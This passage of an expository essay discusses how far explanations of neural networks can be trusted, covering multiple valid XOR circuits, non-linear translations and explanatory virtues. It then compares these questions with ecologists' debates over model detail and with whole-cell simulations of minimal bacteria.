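Pîslar and colleagues point out that if 70% of swaps succeed, the explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading. This is a form of Rudin's worry about the missing 10%. They therefore apply each hypothesis only to the inputs on which it meets a chosen standard, and assign the other inputs to the empty hypothesis. They measure an explanation's strength as the share of inputs assigned a non-empty hypothesis.

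Pîslar and colleagues also tried this on a task with 64 short logical expressions. When they required perfect faithfulness, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, while some combinations of two covered 75% or 88%. When they accepted 80% faithfulness, single hypotheses covered all of the inputs. Researchers can choose between an explanation that is somewhat wrong about all inputs and one that is right about some but doesn't cover the rest. The second would usually be safer for a reader. However, the method sorts inputs one at a time and doesn't give a rule for what the covered inputs have in common, so a reader would need a list to know when the explanation applies.

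### Too many explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass all these tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025) mention two research teams who studied the same algorithmic task and proposed apparently valid but incompatible mechanisms for the same model. To find out how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained very small networks, for which they could list every possible explanation.

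Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, a logical operation that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Theirs had two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each of these could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 mappings.

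Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

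These totals probably overstate the problem. The full network may not rely on a sub-network that computes XOR when run alone. Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction is stricter than current practice, because it has to account for the parts that an explanation leaves out. They also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network might contain both, with one as a backup. And XOR has only four distinct inputs, which allow 16 ordered pairs for a swap, compared with a million for the digits, so there are few chances to catch a wrong hypothesis.

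Still, two different algorithms passed the causal test perfectly, and more explanations passed as the networks grew. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

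Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no one true way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both accounts are mechanistic. This argument is convincing for descriptions at different levels of detail, but it applies less well to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the goal and method of simplification fixed.

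### When the translation does the work

In the example with three digits, the partial sum was in a known group of units. In real networks, a feature is usually spread over many units, so researchers train a reversible translation that rewrites a layer's activity as new variables, swap the value of one variable, and translate back. They normally allow only linear translations, which amount to rotating the space of activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens without it.

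Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, given some further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input, and for every possible output, each layer must have some state that produces it. The algorithm's steps must also fit into the order of the network's layers. The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, though they note settings in which some fail.

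If a layer still contains all the information in the input, a powerful enough translation can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and write back whatever activity makes the network give that answer. The swaps then all succeed because the translation itself carries out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such translations on Pythia, a family of small language models. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the correct next word is the recipient's name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. Linear translations came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training.

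Accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to train the translation. Testing an explanation on unfamiliar material is therefore a useful safeguard, but Sutter and colleagues can't say in general how much generalisation is enough, or give a principled limit on how complex a translation may be. If the translation is restricted to linear functions, the theorem no longer applies, but the explanation would miss features stored non-linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store features this way. They advise deciding case by case.

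It seems sensible to me to count the translation as part of the explanation. "It tracks the order of the names" is short, but the full explanation is much longer if it takes a separate neural network to find that order in random activity. The same problem came up earlier with probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a network. Researchers tried measuring a probe's description length, among other remedies, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy.

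In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that people who build simplified stand-ins for a model supply their own abstractions, which others can then mistake for the model's. The random Pythia models are an extreme example. This doesn't show that every simplified explanation has the same fault, and the failure on new names suggests that experiments can sometimes detect it.

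### Weighing simplicity against fit

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network's behaviour has only one correct explanation. They define this "ur-explanation" as the ideal account of the behaviour in terms of the structures the network learned, and call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches this account. The XOR results don't refute their claim, because several explanations can pass a test when only one is true. But if researchers can't distinguish the candidates with current tests, they need other reasons to choose between them.

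Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* lists qualities that make an explanation good, called explanatory virtues, which it takes from the philosophy of science. A good explanation should be accurate, consistent and simple. It should make precise predictions that could turn out false, hold for new data, cover many observations together, and appeal to general laws. It should also be "hard to vary", meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard these virtues as signs that an explanation is true, not just as conveniences for the reader.

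They find sparse autoencoders and circuits weak on unification and general laws. A circuit explains one behaviour, and researchers seldom ask how it relates to circuits for other behaviours. They criticise sparse autoencoders because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear justification. Some of the resulting features may help rebuild a layer's activity but have little effect on what the model does.

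Simplicity is harder to pin down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, its description length, and its Kolmogorov complexity. These can rank the same explanations differently, and they call the choice of a suitable measure an open question. They do give a formula that trades simplicity against fit. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

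log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability of the observed data according to E. If both terms are in bits, an extra clause that costs 10 bits is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable.

This formula doesn't settle how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. Its result depends on the measure of complexity, which is still undecided. It also compares an explanation only with its near neighbours, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary. And it gives no credit for a clause about a behaviour that never occurs in the data, even if that is what an engineer most needs to know about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers should aim for the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but several points on the frontier can qualify, and the explanatory virtues don't determine which to choose.

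Compact proofs, the method they rate most highly, make the trade-off measurable without deciding how to balance its two sides. Researchers use an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain level, and prefer proofs that are short and guarantee a level close to the true one. For the network that adds three digits, the brute-force proof runs the network on all 1,000 inputs. Suppose L holds only the sum of x and y, and the network passes z on separately. Then the proof only has to check that the 100 pairs of x and y produce 19 patterns at L, one for each sum, and that each pattern gives the right answer with each of the 10 values of z, which takes 290 checks. If 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 left different patterns at L, the shortcut would fail, or the proof would have to allow for the difference and guarantee a lower accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this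 kind for much larger models, where superposition adds noise.

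## What did ecologists learn from very detailed models?

Ecologists have argued since the 1960s about how much detail a model of a complicated system should contain. In a lake or a grassland, hundreds of species eat, shade, infect and fertilise one another while the weather changes, so no model can include everything.

Kenneth Watt, a mathematical ecologist who had studied outbreaks of an insect pest in Canadian forests, thought the short equations of traditional ecology were bound to fail because they were so unrealistic. He wanted researchers to measure every variable that might matter, use statistics to find the ones that did, build those into a computer model, and run it to learn how to manage the real system. This approach became part of systems ecology. A rival group, which included Robert MacArthur, E. O. Wilson and Richard Levins, looked for mathematical principles by leaving most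 things out. Wilson said in an interview that they didn't even try to account for things like sudden changes in weather.

### The grassland model

Systems ecology attracted far more public money than ecologists were used to. Between 1970 and 1974, the US Congress gave $40 million to the American part of the International Biological Program. In the American program's five "biome" studies, teams built computer models of large ecosystems such as deciduous forest and grassland. Congress hoped these models would help solve practical environmental problems.

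George Van Dyne directed the grassland study from Colorado. Van Dyne and Anway reported in 1976 that scientists from many disciplines had collected data at 11 sites in the western grasslands to run and check the models. The main model was called ELM. *The Shortgrass Steppe and Ecosystem Modeling* lists its submodels, which covered plant growth, cattle, grasshoppers, soil temperature and water, and the cycling of nutrients through the soil. Postdoctoral researchers wrote the submodels and then linked them. ELM was intended for all the programme's grassland sites, and researchers changed its parameters to move it to a new one.

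ELM's developers wanted to predict how a grassland would respond to changes such as added cattle or fertiliser. But they didn't know enough about the biological processes that control a grassland, and they lacked the data to test whether the model responded correctly to such changes. The lack of test data was especially serious for this purpose, because a model can reproduce a grassland as it is and still be wrong about what happens when the herd doubles. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network can match its outputs but fail when researchers alter the network's internals.

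The work on ELM still had value. *Five Decades of Ecosystem Model Development* (Del Grosso and Parton, 2016) counts ELM among the first ecosystem models. William Parton, who had worked on ELM, later led the development of Century, a model of plants and soils. Century's developers took nearly the opposite approach, using the simplest formula they could for each essential process. Its only weather inputs are monthly temperature and rainfall, and researchers have applied it to grasslands, forests, shrublands and farmland. Century's wider use suggests that ELM had more detail than it needed, but Century's developers also had years of additional knowledge.

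Levins wrote in 1993 that the very large models of biomes, epidemics and the world economy had not been conspicuously more precise than simpler ones. He was hardly neutral, and he gave no figures. (In 1968 he had reviewed a book by Watt and warned against "Fortran ecology", after the programming language.)

### Levins's three strategies

Levins set out his position before the biome studies began, in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). He wanted to combine population genetics, which usually assumed a constant environment, with population ecology, which ignored evolution. A "brute force" model of everything involved might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, and he expected it to fail for three reasons. Some parameters would each take a lifetime to measure. The equations would have no exact solution and would exceed the capacity of even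 good computers. Even if someone solved them, the answer, a long expression made of parameters, "would have no meaning for us".

Faster computers have since removed much of the difficulty with calculation. The difficulty with meaning, which Bonini also had with his simulated firm, depends partly on how people write the model down. A table of the effects of 30 species on one another has 900 entries, but they are all of the same kind, so anyone who understands one entry knows what the table means. That isn't enough to know what the 30 species will do. Measurement is still a serious obstacle in ecology. If the effect of one species on another also depends on a third, there are 27,000 numbers to measure instead of 900. Network researchers don't have this obstacle, because they can read out every weight.

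Levins concluded that modellers can't get as much generality, realism and precision as possible from a single model. He described three strategies, each of which gives up one of these qualities:

- Many fishery biologists, and Watt, gave up generality. They measured the few things that matter to one population over a short period, and got precise predictions for that population.
- Physicists who had moved into biology gave up realism. They used general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags and crowding. They hoped that the errors would cancel out, or that any mismatch with nature would show them what to add.
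- Levins and MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, or that a curve bends a certain way. Their predictions were therefore comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species.

According to Levins, whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the question. The founders of population genetics knew that environments change, but they assumed a constant one because they were asking whether weak natural selection could cause evolution. If a gene's advantage varies between 0.1% and 1%, its effect will be somewhere between the effects of those two constant values, so including the variation would only have complicated the answer. The same assumption would not suit a biologist studying how species adapt to changing environments, because it would remove the changes they adapt to.

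### The intersection of independent lies

Even a model that gives up precision contains artificial assumptions, and a result may come from them instead of from the biology. Levins therefore recommended building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If all the models led to a similar result, he called it a robust theorem, meaning that it depends little on how any one model simplifies.

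His main example was the claim that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. To illustrate his first model with invented numbers, suppose 60% of an environment is wet and the rest is dry. One type of animal quadruples each generation in wet conditions and shrinks to a quarter in dry ones. Another type does the reverse. A population always split evenly between the two types multiplies by 2.125 each generation in either condition.

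If wet and dry patches lie side by side and every animal passes through many of both, the growth rates average out. The wet specialist then multiplies by 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 2.5 per generation, which beats the mixed population's 2.125. But if whole generations are unpredictably wet or dry, the rates multiply, which favours variety. Over six wet generations and four dry ones, the wet type grows by a factor of 4⁶ × 0.25⁴ = 16, while the mixed population grows by a factor of 2.125¹⁰, or about 1,900.

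This model has only two kinds of condition. Levins's next model has a continuous range, and each species has a fixed amount of fitness to distribute across that range. The best strategy in a patchy environment is to put all of it into the most common condition, but in an unpredictable environment it is best to divide it among the conditions in proportion to how often each occurs. Both models assume that evolution moves populations toward the best available strategy. Neither includes genetics, so Levins added a model with a single gene in two versions, which supported the same general conclusion.

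Levins contrasted this with a result that isn't robust, the claim that species with a higher rate of increase have smaller average populations. He said that it can be derived from a standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its rate of increase, and K is the number of animals the environment can support. But in this equation a high r also makes the population crash faster whenever it is above K, which biologists never meant r to represent. Levins pointed out that adding predators can reverse the result. If predators remove a share p of the population per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

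Comparing models also helped Levins find good summary quantities, which he called "sufficient parameters". They are far fewer than the underlying quantities, but together they contain most of the important information about the level that interests the biologist. One is the uncertainty of a species' environment. Changes over time, patchiness, scarce food and ways of hunting all seemed to affect the range of conditions a species can use by making its environment more or less uncertain. Another is fitness, which summarises all the physiological interactions of an organism's genes.

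Using sufficient parameters is a form of coarse-graining, so it loses information. Someone who knows only that an environment is uncertain can't tell whether the cause is variable weather or scarce food. Levins therefore wanted other models to connect each sufficient parameter to its components. He thought a satisfactory theory would usually be a cluster of models, some alternatives to one another and some nested inside others.

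Levins also acknowledged that biologists' summary quantities are partly a matter of choice. To measure how widely a species is spread across habitats, they can take its share p in each habitat and calculate 1/Σp², which gives 2 for a species split equally between two habitats and 1.22 for one split 90 to 10. Another measure uses logarithms. Levins applied both to fruit flies from 21 collections in Puerto Rico. *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than an unnamed relative on the logarithmic measure (14.4 against 13.9) but a narrower one on the first (10.5 against 12.0). Levins said that neither measure was the "true" one and recommended reporting both.

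### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In 1993, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that Levins had neither defined generality, realism and precision nor shown that they conflict. They proposed their own definitions, which Plutynski (2006) quotes in *Strategies of model building in population genetics*. A model is more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it includes more independent variables known to have an effect, and precise if it gives exact numerical predictions.

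Under these definitions, a modeller can sometimes improve one quality without losing any of the others. Orzack and Sober compared two equations for the growth of a population N:

dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + aN²

The longer equation is more realistic because it includes crowding. It is at least as general, because setting a to zero gives the shorter equation. It also gives exact predictions once a biologist has estimated r and a. Orzack and Sober also worried that Levins's view made the choice between models a matter of taste. They wanted biologists to compare models by their assumptions and their fit to data.

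In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered that he had claimed only that the three qualities can't all be at their maximum, not that they can't increase together. He plotted the available models on a chart with one quality on each axis. A poor model lies well inside the cloud of points, so it is easy to improve in both qualities. At the edge of the cloud, improving one quality reduces the other. This edge is a trade-off frontier, like the one for explanations of networks. If the cloud were a rectangle, there would be no trade-off, because the model in its far corner would be the best in both qualities, but Levins thought that anyone who believed this should have to prove it. He asked "why would anyone ever stop adding terms?" if extra terms always improved a model in every way.

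Levins also argued that zero differs in kind from every other value of a. Even a very slight effect of crowding eventually stops a population from growing, while a population with no such effect grows forever. A biologist who adds a factor to a model also has to look for it, think about it and perhaps control it in experiments.

Extra detail can even make a model less realistic. In an example from Levins, a model represents plants' need for nutrients with one variable. If a biologist replaces that variable with zinc and magnesium, the model has more variables, but it now implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter. The example shows that counting known causes, as Orzack and Sober's definition does, isn't enough to judge how realistic a model is.

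Orzack and Sober were also sceptical of robustness. If every model in a group is false, a result that follows from all of them can still be false. Levins replied that his models were only partly false. Suppose they share a core assumption but differ in their simplifications. If the core assumption implies a result when combined with each simplification, and the simplifications cover every possibility, then the core assumption implies the result on its own. In practice the simplifications rarely cover every possibility, so a biologist gains confidence only to the extent that they are varied. The core assumption must also be true, which biologists have to check by observation. This reply answers the logical objection, but agreement between models is weak evidence if all the modellers have overlooked the same thing.

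Plutynski defends Levins by treating the trade-off as practical, not logical. Biologists often can't build a model that is accurate in every detail, so they use different models for different questions. Her example is a calculation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura in 1968. A population of N animals has 2N copies of each gene. If each copy mutates at a rate u, and the mutations have no effect on survival, then 2Nu new ones appear per generation. Each has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. The rate at which mutations spread to the whole population is therefore

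2Nu × 1/(2N) = u

so it doesn't depend on the size of the population.

Almost no real population fits Kimura's assumptions exactly, but biologists can use his model as a baseline for detecting natural selection because it leaves selection out. John McDonald and Martin Kreitman used it this way in 1991 to study a gene in closely related species of fruit fly. If mutations have no effect on survival, the ratio of mutations that change the protein to those that don't should be the same between species as within them. McDonald and Kreitman found more protein-changing differences between the species than this predicts, and concluded that natural selection had favoured some of them.

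The philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg made the debate more exact in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building* (2009) by separating different kinds of trade-off. In a strict trade-off, more of one quality always means less of the other. In a weaker kind, the two qualities can't increase together, but one may increase while the other stays the same. In the weakest kind, which they named after Levins, the only limit is that the two can't both be at their maximum.

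For example, suppose a model covers any population that grows by between 1% and 5% a year, and a biologist narrows this to between 2% and 3%. The model no longer covers a possible population that grows by 4%, and it doesn't cover any new ones. If generality means the number of possible populations covered, the trade-off with precision is strict. If it means the number of real ones, the change may leave generality the same, because perhaps every real population grows by 2.5%, but it can't increase it. Both results hold whatever the limits of human memory or computer speed, so some trade-offs in modelling would remain even for a reader with unlimited ability. The trade-off between detail and understanding would disappear for such a reader, because it depends on who is trying to understand.

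Rice (2025) argues in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* that this literature concentrates on how models represent the world and leaves out many of the practical trade-offs that modellers face. The trade-off Rice describes isn't strict, and the best way to handle it depends on the context.

### Measuring the value of detail

Even if there is a frontier, a modeller can't work out from these arguments how much detail to include. Costanza and Sklar (1985), in *Articulation, Accuracy and Effectiveness of Mathematical Models*, looked for an answer in 87 published models of freshwater wetlands and shallow lakes. One of the swamp models had a single component, and another had 110.

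They scored each model's detail, which they called articulation, separately for components, time and space. With N divisions, such as N components or N time steps, the score is

100 × (N − 1)/(k + N − 1)

so each extra division adds less than the one before. They set k at 50 for components, 1,000 for time steps and 5,000 for spatial units, because they judged components the hardest to add and spatial units the easiest. A model with 50 components, 1,000 time steps and 5,000 spatial units scores about 50 on each.

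Accuracy was the share of the variation in past data that the model accounted for. To get a model's effectiveness, Costanza and Sklar multiplied its accuracy by its articulation for components, time and space in turn, and averaged the results. If the data were less detailed than the model, they used the data's articulation instead. A simulation with 10,000 time steps therefore got little credit for that detail if the data had only 24 measurements.

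Accuracy fell as articulation, or level of detail, rose. Costanza and Sklar wrote that one tended to learn "much about little" from the accurate models and "little about much" from the detailed ones. Effectiveness was highest at intermediate articulation.

The peak in the middle is less informative than it seems, because it partly results from the formula. If accuracy falls steadily from 1 to 0 as articulation rises from 0 to 100, their product must be highest halfway. The drop in accuracy is more interesting, since extra parameters usually help a model fit past data. Costanza and Sklar thought complexity and cost were probably the reasons for it.

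The evidence for this fall is fairly weak, however. Costanza and Sklar compared different models of different places, not versions of one model with more or less detail. Many of the publications didn't include enough information to calculate the model's accuracy. For others, Costanza and Sklar traced the published graphs with a digitiser, which introduced an error of about 5–10%. They also measured how well the models fit past data, and a good fit doesn't guarantee good forecasts.

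Elizabeth Fulton, Anthony Smith and Craig Johnson came to a similar conclusion in *Effect of Complexity on Marine Ecosystem Models* (2003). They described a hump-shaped relationship, in which a model's performance improves with detail up to a point and then gets worse. Some fisheries scientists now build "models of intermediate complexity". They start from a management question, include only the few species and processes relevant to it, and estimate the parameters by fitting the model to data.

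There is a good statistical reason to expect a hump. Adding an important process to a model removes the errors caused by leaving it out, but also adds parameters that someone has to estimate. Suppose a prediction is the product of several rates, each with an independent error of about 10%. With four rates, the prediction is typically off by about 20%, and with 25 rates by about 50%. At some point, another process adds more error than it removes. Levins made the same point in 1993, and added that complex models are often more sensitive to their parameters and can become chaotic.

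Fitting many parameters to limited data can also make a model overfit, which means that it reproduces the noise in the data as well as the real pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ecology* entry notes that critics accuse detailed ecosystem models of this. Critics also complain that these models apply to only one system. The best amount of detail would increase with more data, so it depends on how much ecologists know and isn't a fixed property of the ecosystem.

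### Letting patterns choose the detail

Knowing that the best model is neither very simple nor very complex doesn't help much in building one. Volker Grimm and colleagues proposed a procedure for doing so in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (2005). They focused mainly on individual-based models, which simulate each animal or plant separately, so that the population's behaviour emerges from that of its members. Such models can grow almost without limit, because modellers can always add more detail about each organism.

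The modeller starts with a question and collects several patterns that ecologists have observed in the real system. These should come from different levels, such as the behaviour of individuals and the size of the population. The patterns can be crude, such as "trout move to slower water during floods".

The patterns then determine what goes into the model. It has to contain the variables in which the patterns could appear, and anything else needs a separate justification. Natural beech forests, for example, form a mosaic of patches at different stages of development, which a flat grid could reproduce. But the stages also differ in how their leaves are distributed between the forest floor and the canopy. To reproduce this pattern, a model needs several vertical layers, though not the chemistry of each leaf.

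Next, the modeller tests different theories of how individuals behave and rejects those that fail to reproduce the patterns. Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey did this in 2002 with simulated trout, which had to choose where in a stream to feed. They compared three rules, under which the fish maximised their growth, their immediate chance of survival, or their chance of surviving and growing large enough to breed. Only the last rule reproduced all six patterns that Railsback and Harvey had taken from observations of real trout.

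Several weak patterns can be more useful than one strong one. If a wrong theory has a 1 in 5 chance of reproducing each of six independent patterns, it has a 1 in 15,625 chance of reproducing all six. Real patterns are rarely independent, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

The modeller can use the same approach to estimate parameters that nobody can measure directly. This involves running the model with many combinations of values and keeping those that reproduce the patterns. Finally, the model should make predictions about things that played no part in building it, because a pattern that the modeller adjusted the model to reproduce can't count as a successful prediction. The beech forest model correctly predicted features of the canopy's age structure that its developers hadn't considered when they designed or tested it.

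Grimm and colleagues argued that this procedure leads modellers to an intermediate level of complexity where a model is most useful. They called it the Medawar zone, after the biologist Peter Medawar. A model that explains only one pattern is too simple, because many wrong mechanisms could produce that pattern, while a model that includes all the available data is too complex to analyse. They illustrated this with a curve that they sketched rather than measured. Their procedure gives modellers a way to decide whether a particular detail belongs in a model, and the patterns may require a lot of detail.

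### The case for detailed models

Simple models aren't automatically general, either. *Do Simple Models Lead to Generality in Ecology?* (2013), by Matthew Evans and colleagues including Orzack, Weisberg and Grimm, criticised ecologists for assuming that they are. Somebody has to test whether a short equation applies everywhere, even if it mentions no particular place. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, models of competition developed for animals work less well for plants because they leave out the physical environment, which strongly affects how plants compete. Evans and colleagues argued that a complex model can be more general if it contains the processes that make one place different from another. ELM's developers had the same hope, and wanted to move their model between sites by changing its parameters. The argument shows only that detailed models can be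 general, not that they usually are.

The strongest practical reason for detail is that ecologists have to predict the effects of new conditions, such as a changed climate or a new kind of disturbance. Railsback, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirical ecology to support mechanistic modelling* that a model fitted to past data on a whole system assumes that the underlying mechanisms will stay the same, which is risky when conditions change. A model built from the behaviour and physiology of individuals can still work in new conditions, as long as the individuals respond as the model assumes.

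Railsback and colleagues also respond to the argument that more parameters mean more error. They say it applies to simple models whose parameters all come from limited data on the whole system. In an individual-based model, researchers can often study a mechanism separately. For example, they can measure in a laboratory how quickly a fish digests food, without any data on the fish population. The uncertainty then depends less on the number of parameters than on how well ecologists understand the mechanisms. This seems right, but measuring parts one at a time can't show whether a model has left out an important part or connected the parts wrongly.

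Their own trout model, inSTREAM, simulates individual fish to help officials decide how much water to leave in a river when people also want it for hydropower and water supply. Its developers have worked on it for 25 years and drew on about 150 published studies to represent the trout's life cycle. At one site, the model predicted that the trout would die out because muddy water would stop them from finding enough food. The real trout survived, and when researchers investigated, they found that trout in muddy water feed in a way the model didn't include.

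The model's forecast failed in the kind of unfamiliar conditions that are supposed to justify using detailed models. But because the model made a specific assumption about feeding, the researchers knew where to look for the mistake. A failed statistical trend would have given them fewer clues.

Railsback and colleagues recommend including only enough physiology to produce realistic growth and survival, and only enough behaviour to show how it affects the population. This is much closer to pattern-oriented modelling than to the brute-force approach that Levins criticised. Their examples come from successful research programmes, several of them their own, and they don't compare the forecasts with those of simpler models. The examples therefore show that detailed models can be useful, but not how often the extra detail is worth the effort.

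A model this detailed is too complex to understand by reading its equations. Ecologists study it by experimenting on it, much as they would on a real population, except that they can change one thing at a time and repeat the run. Researchers have used BEEHAVE, a model of a honey bee colony, to find out at which stage of a bee's life pesticides harm the colony most. An analysis of inSTREAM showed that its results depended heavily on how water depth affects the risk from fish-eating birds, and other researchers then measured that effect in a real stream.

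Such experiments can also test whether a simpler description is good enough. DEPONS, a model of porpoises in the North Sea, simulates how noise from wind farm construction affects the animals' feeding, survival and breeding. Officials commonly judge the harm by the number of porpoises exposed to the noise. In the model, this number poorly predicted the effect on the population, which depended strongly on the season. A regulator can use that result to reschedule construction without knowing how the rest of the model works.

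## What did systems biology learn from simulating whole cells, and does it apply to networks?

Detailed ecological models suffered partly because nobody can measure everything that happens in a lake or a forest. Systems biologists, who study how a cell's molecules work together, could come closer to including everything by choosing a small organism. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects the human urinary and genital tract, has only 525 genes. *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi et al., 2012) describes a computer model of the bacterium's entire life cycle that includes every gene with a known function.

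### A bacterium in 28 parts

Karr and colleagues divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and building proteins, and wrote a separate submodel for each. The submodels use different kinds of mathematics because biologists know some processes much better than others. For example, the protein breakdown submodel simulates a series of random events, while the metabolism submodel looks for a set of reaction rates that balance one another. All 28 share 16 state variables, which include the number of copies of each molecule and the shape of the cell. For each simulated second, every submodel reads the current values, calculates its contribution and updates the values. This assumes that the processes are roughly independent within a single second. The program repeats this loop thousands of times, until the cell divides.

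The team took more than 1,900 parameters from over 900 publications, and some of them conflicted. One published measurement of the DNA in a cell was less than a third of the calculated weight of the cell's chromosome. Much of the data came from other organisms, because *M. genitalium* is hard to study in a laboratory. The review *Multi-scale models of whole cells* reports that the finished program is nearly 3,000 pages long. Another review, *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, reports that one division took 10 hours to simulate, about as long as the real bacterium takes to divide.

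The simulated cells reproduced the growth rate and chemical composition the team had used to build the model. They also matched some data the team hadn't used, though these tests were often loose. For example, the simulated concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of those in another bacterium, *E. coli*, for every molecule in one data set and 70% in another. The model also predicted quantities that nobody can yet measure, such as the number of collisions between proteins on the chromosome, which was more than 30,000 in each cell cycle.

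A harder test was to delete each gene in turn and predict whether the cell would survive. In over 3,000 simulations, the predictions matched laboratory results with 79% accuracy. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports that 382 of this bacterium's 525 genes are essential, so the simulation did only modestly better than calling every gene essential, which would be right about 73% of the time. But the simulation also shows how each cell fails, which can't be learned from a blanket guess. Some cells that had lost the ability to make proteins grew almost normally at first, then slowed down as their existing proteins ran out.

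### Experiments on a simulation

Karr and colleagues had written the model and could log every molecule at every second, but they still had to investigate its behaviour. In 128 simulated cells, the time before DNA copying began varied by 64% and the time spent copying by 39%, but the length of the whole cell cycle varied by only 9%.

To find out why, the team plotted possible causes against the length of each stage, much as they might have with real cells. The number of free copies of DnaA, the protein that starts DNA copying, accounted for only about half of the variation in the first stage's length. The total stayed steady because a cell that starts copying late has had more time to stockpile dNTPs, the building blocks of DNA, so it copies its DNA faster.

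As an example with invented numbers, suppose a cell needs 4,000 units of dNTPs and makes 10 a minute from the start of its cycle, so the last unit is ready at minute 400. A cell that starts copying its DNA at minute 100 soon uses up its stock and has to wait for more, so copying takes 300 minutes. One that starts at minute 200 takes only 200 minutes, and both finish at minute 400.

Charles Bonini couldn't find an explanation like this for his simulated firm. Karr and colleagues found one for a single regularity in a far larger program. Their explanation takes only a few sentences, but it leaves out almost everything else the cell does. They also needed a lot of supporting software and data to study the model. SimTK, the website that hosts the code, lists a knowledge base, a database of simulations and a visualisation tool alongside it.

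One of the model's wrong predictions also helped researchers find something they had left out. The model predicted that cells without a gene called *lpdA* would die, but real ones survived and grew slowly. Karr and colleagues suspected that another enzyme was doing the same job less efficiently, so they searched the genome for a similar gene. The closest match by far was *nox*. According to the model, its enzyme would need to use only about 5% of its capacity to explain the measured growth.

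Newer simulations include more physical detail. JCVI-syn3A is a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes, which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made by removing most of the genes it could live without. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated its whole cell cycle in three dimensions, including the growth of its membrane and the separation of its chromosomes, in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026). Simulating one 105-minute cycle takes six days, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. The length of the simulated cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real one. The team had refined the model against experiments, so this match isn't a fully independent test.

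Even a picture of this cell has to leave things out. The researchers had to hide all the proteins to see how the chromosome runs through the crowded interior. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a structural model of the same bacterium that contains 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules, even though it is built at half the cell's diameter, or about an eighth of its volume.

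Researchers who use the results simplify them further. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, a follow-up study, replaces much of the full simulation with the average of 50 runs and a few fixed times. Chromosome copying starts at minute 5 and ends at minute 50, the cell's volume has doubled by minute 65, and the cycle ends at minute 105. In the full model, copying starts when DnaA attaches to the chromosome, but a study of how the finished copies separate does not need that detail.

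### Sloppy models

Simplifications like these work when the omitted details hardly affect the result. Physicists at Cornell University developed a way to measure how much such details matter. They call a model sloppy if its predictions depend on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the rest.

For example, suppose a cell makes a protein at rate k, and each copy breaks down at rate d. The amount of protein, x, then changes as

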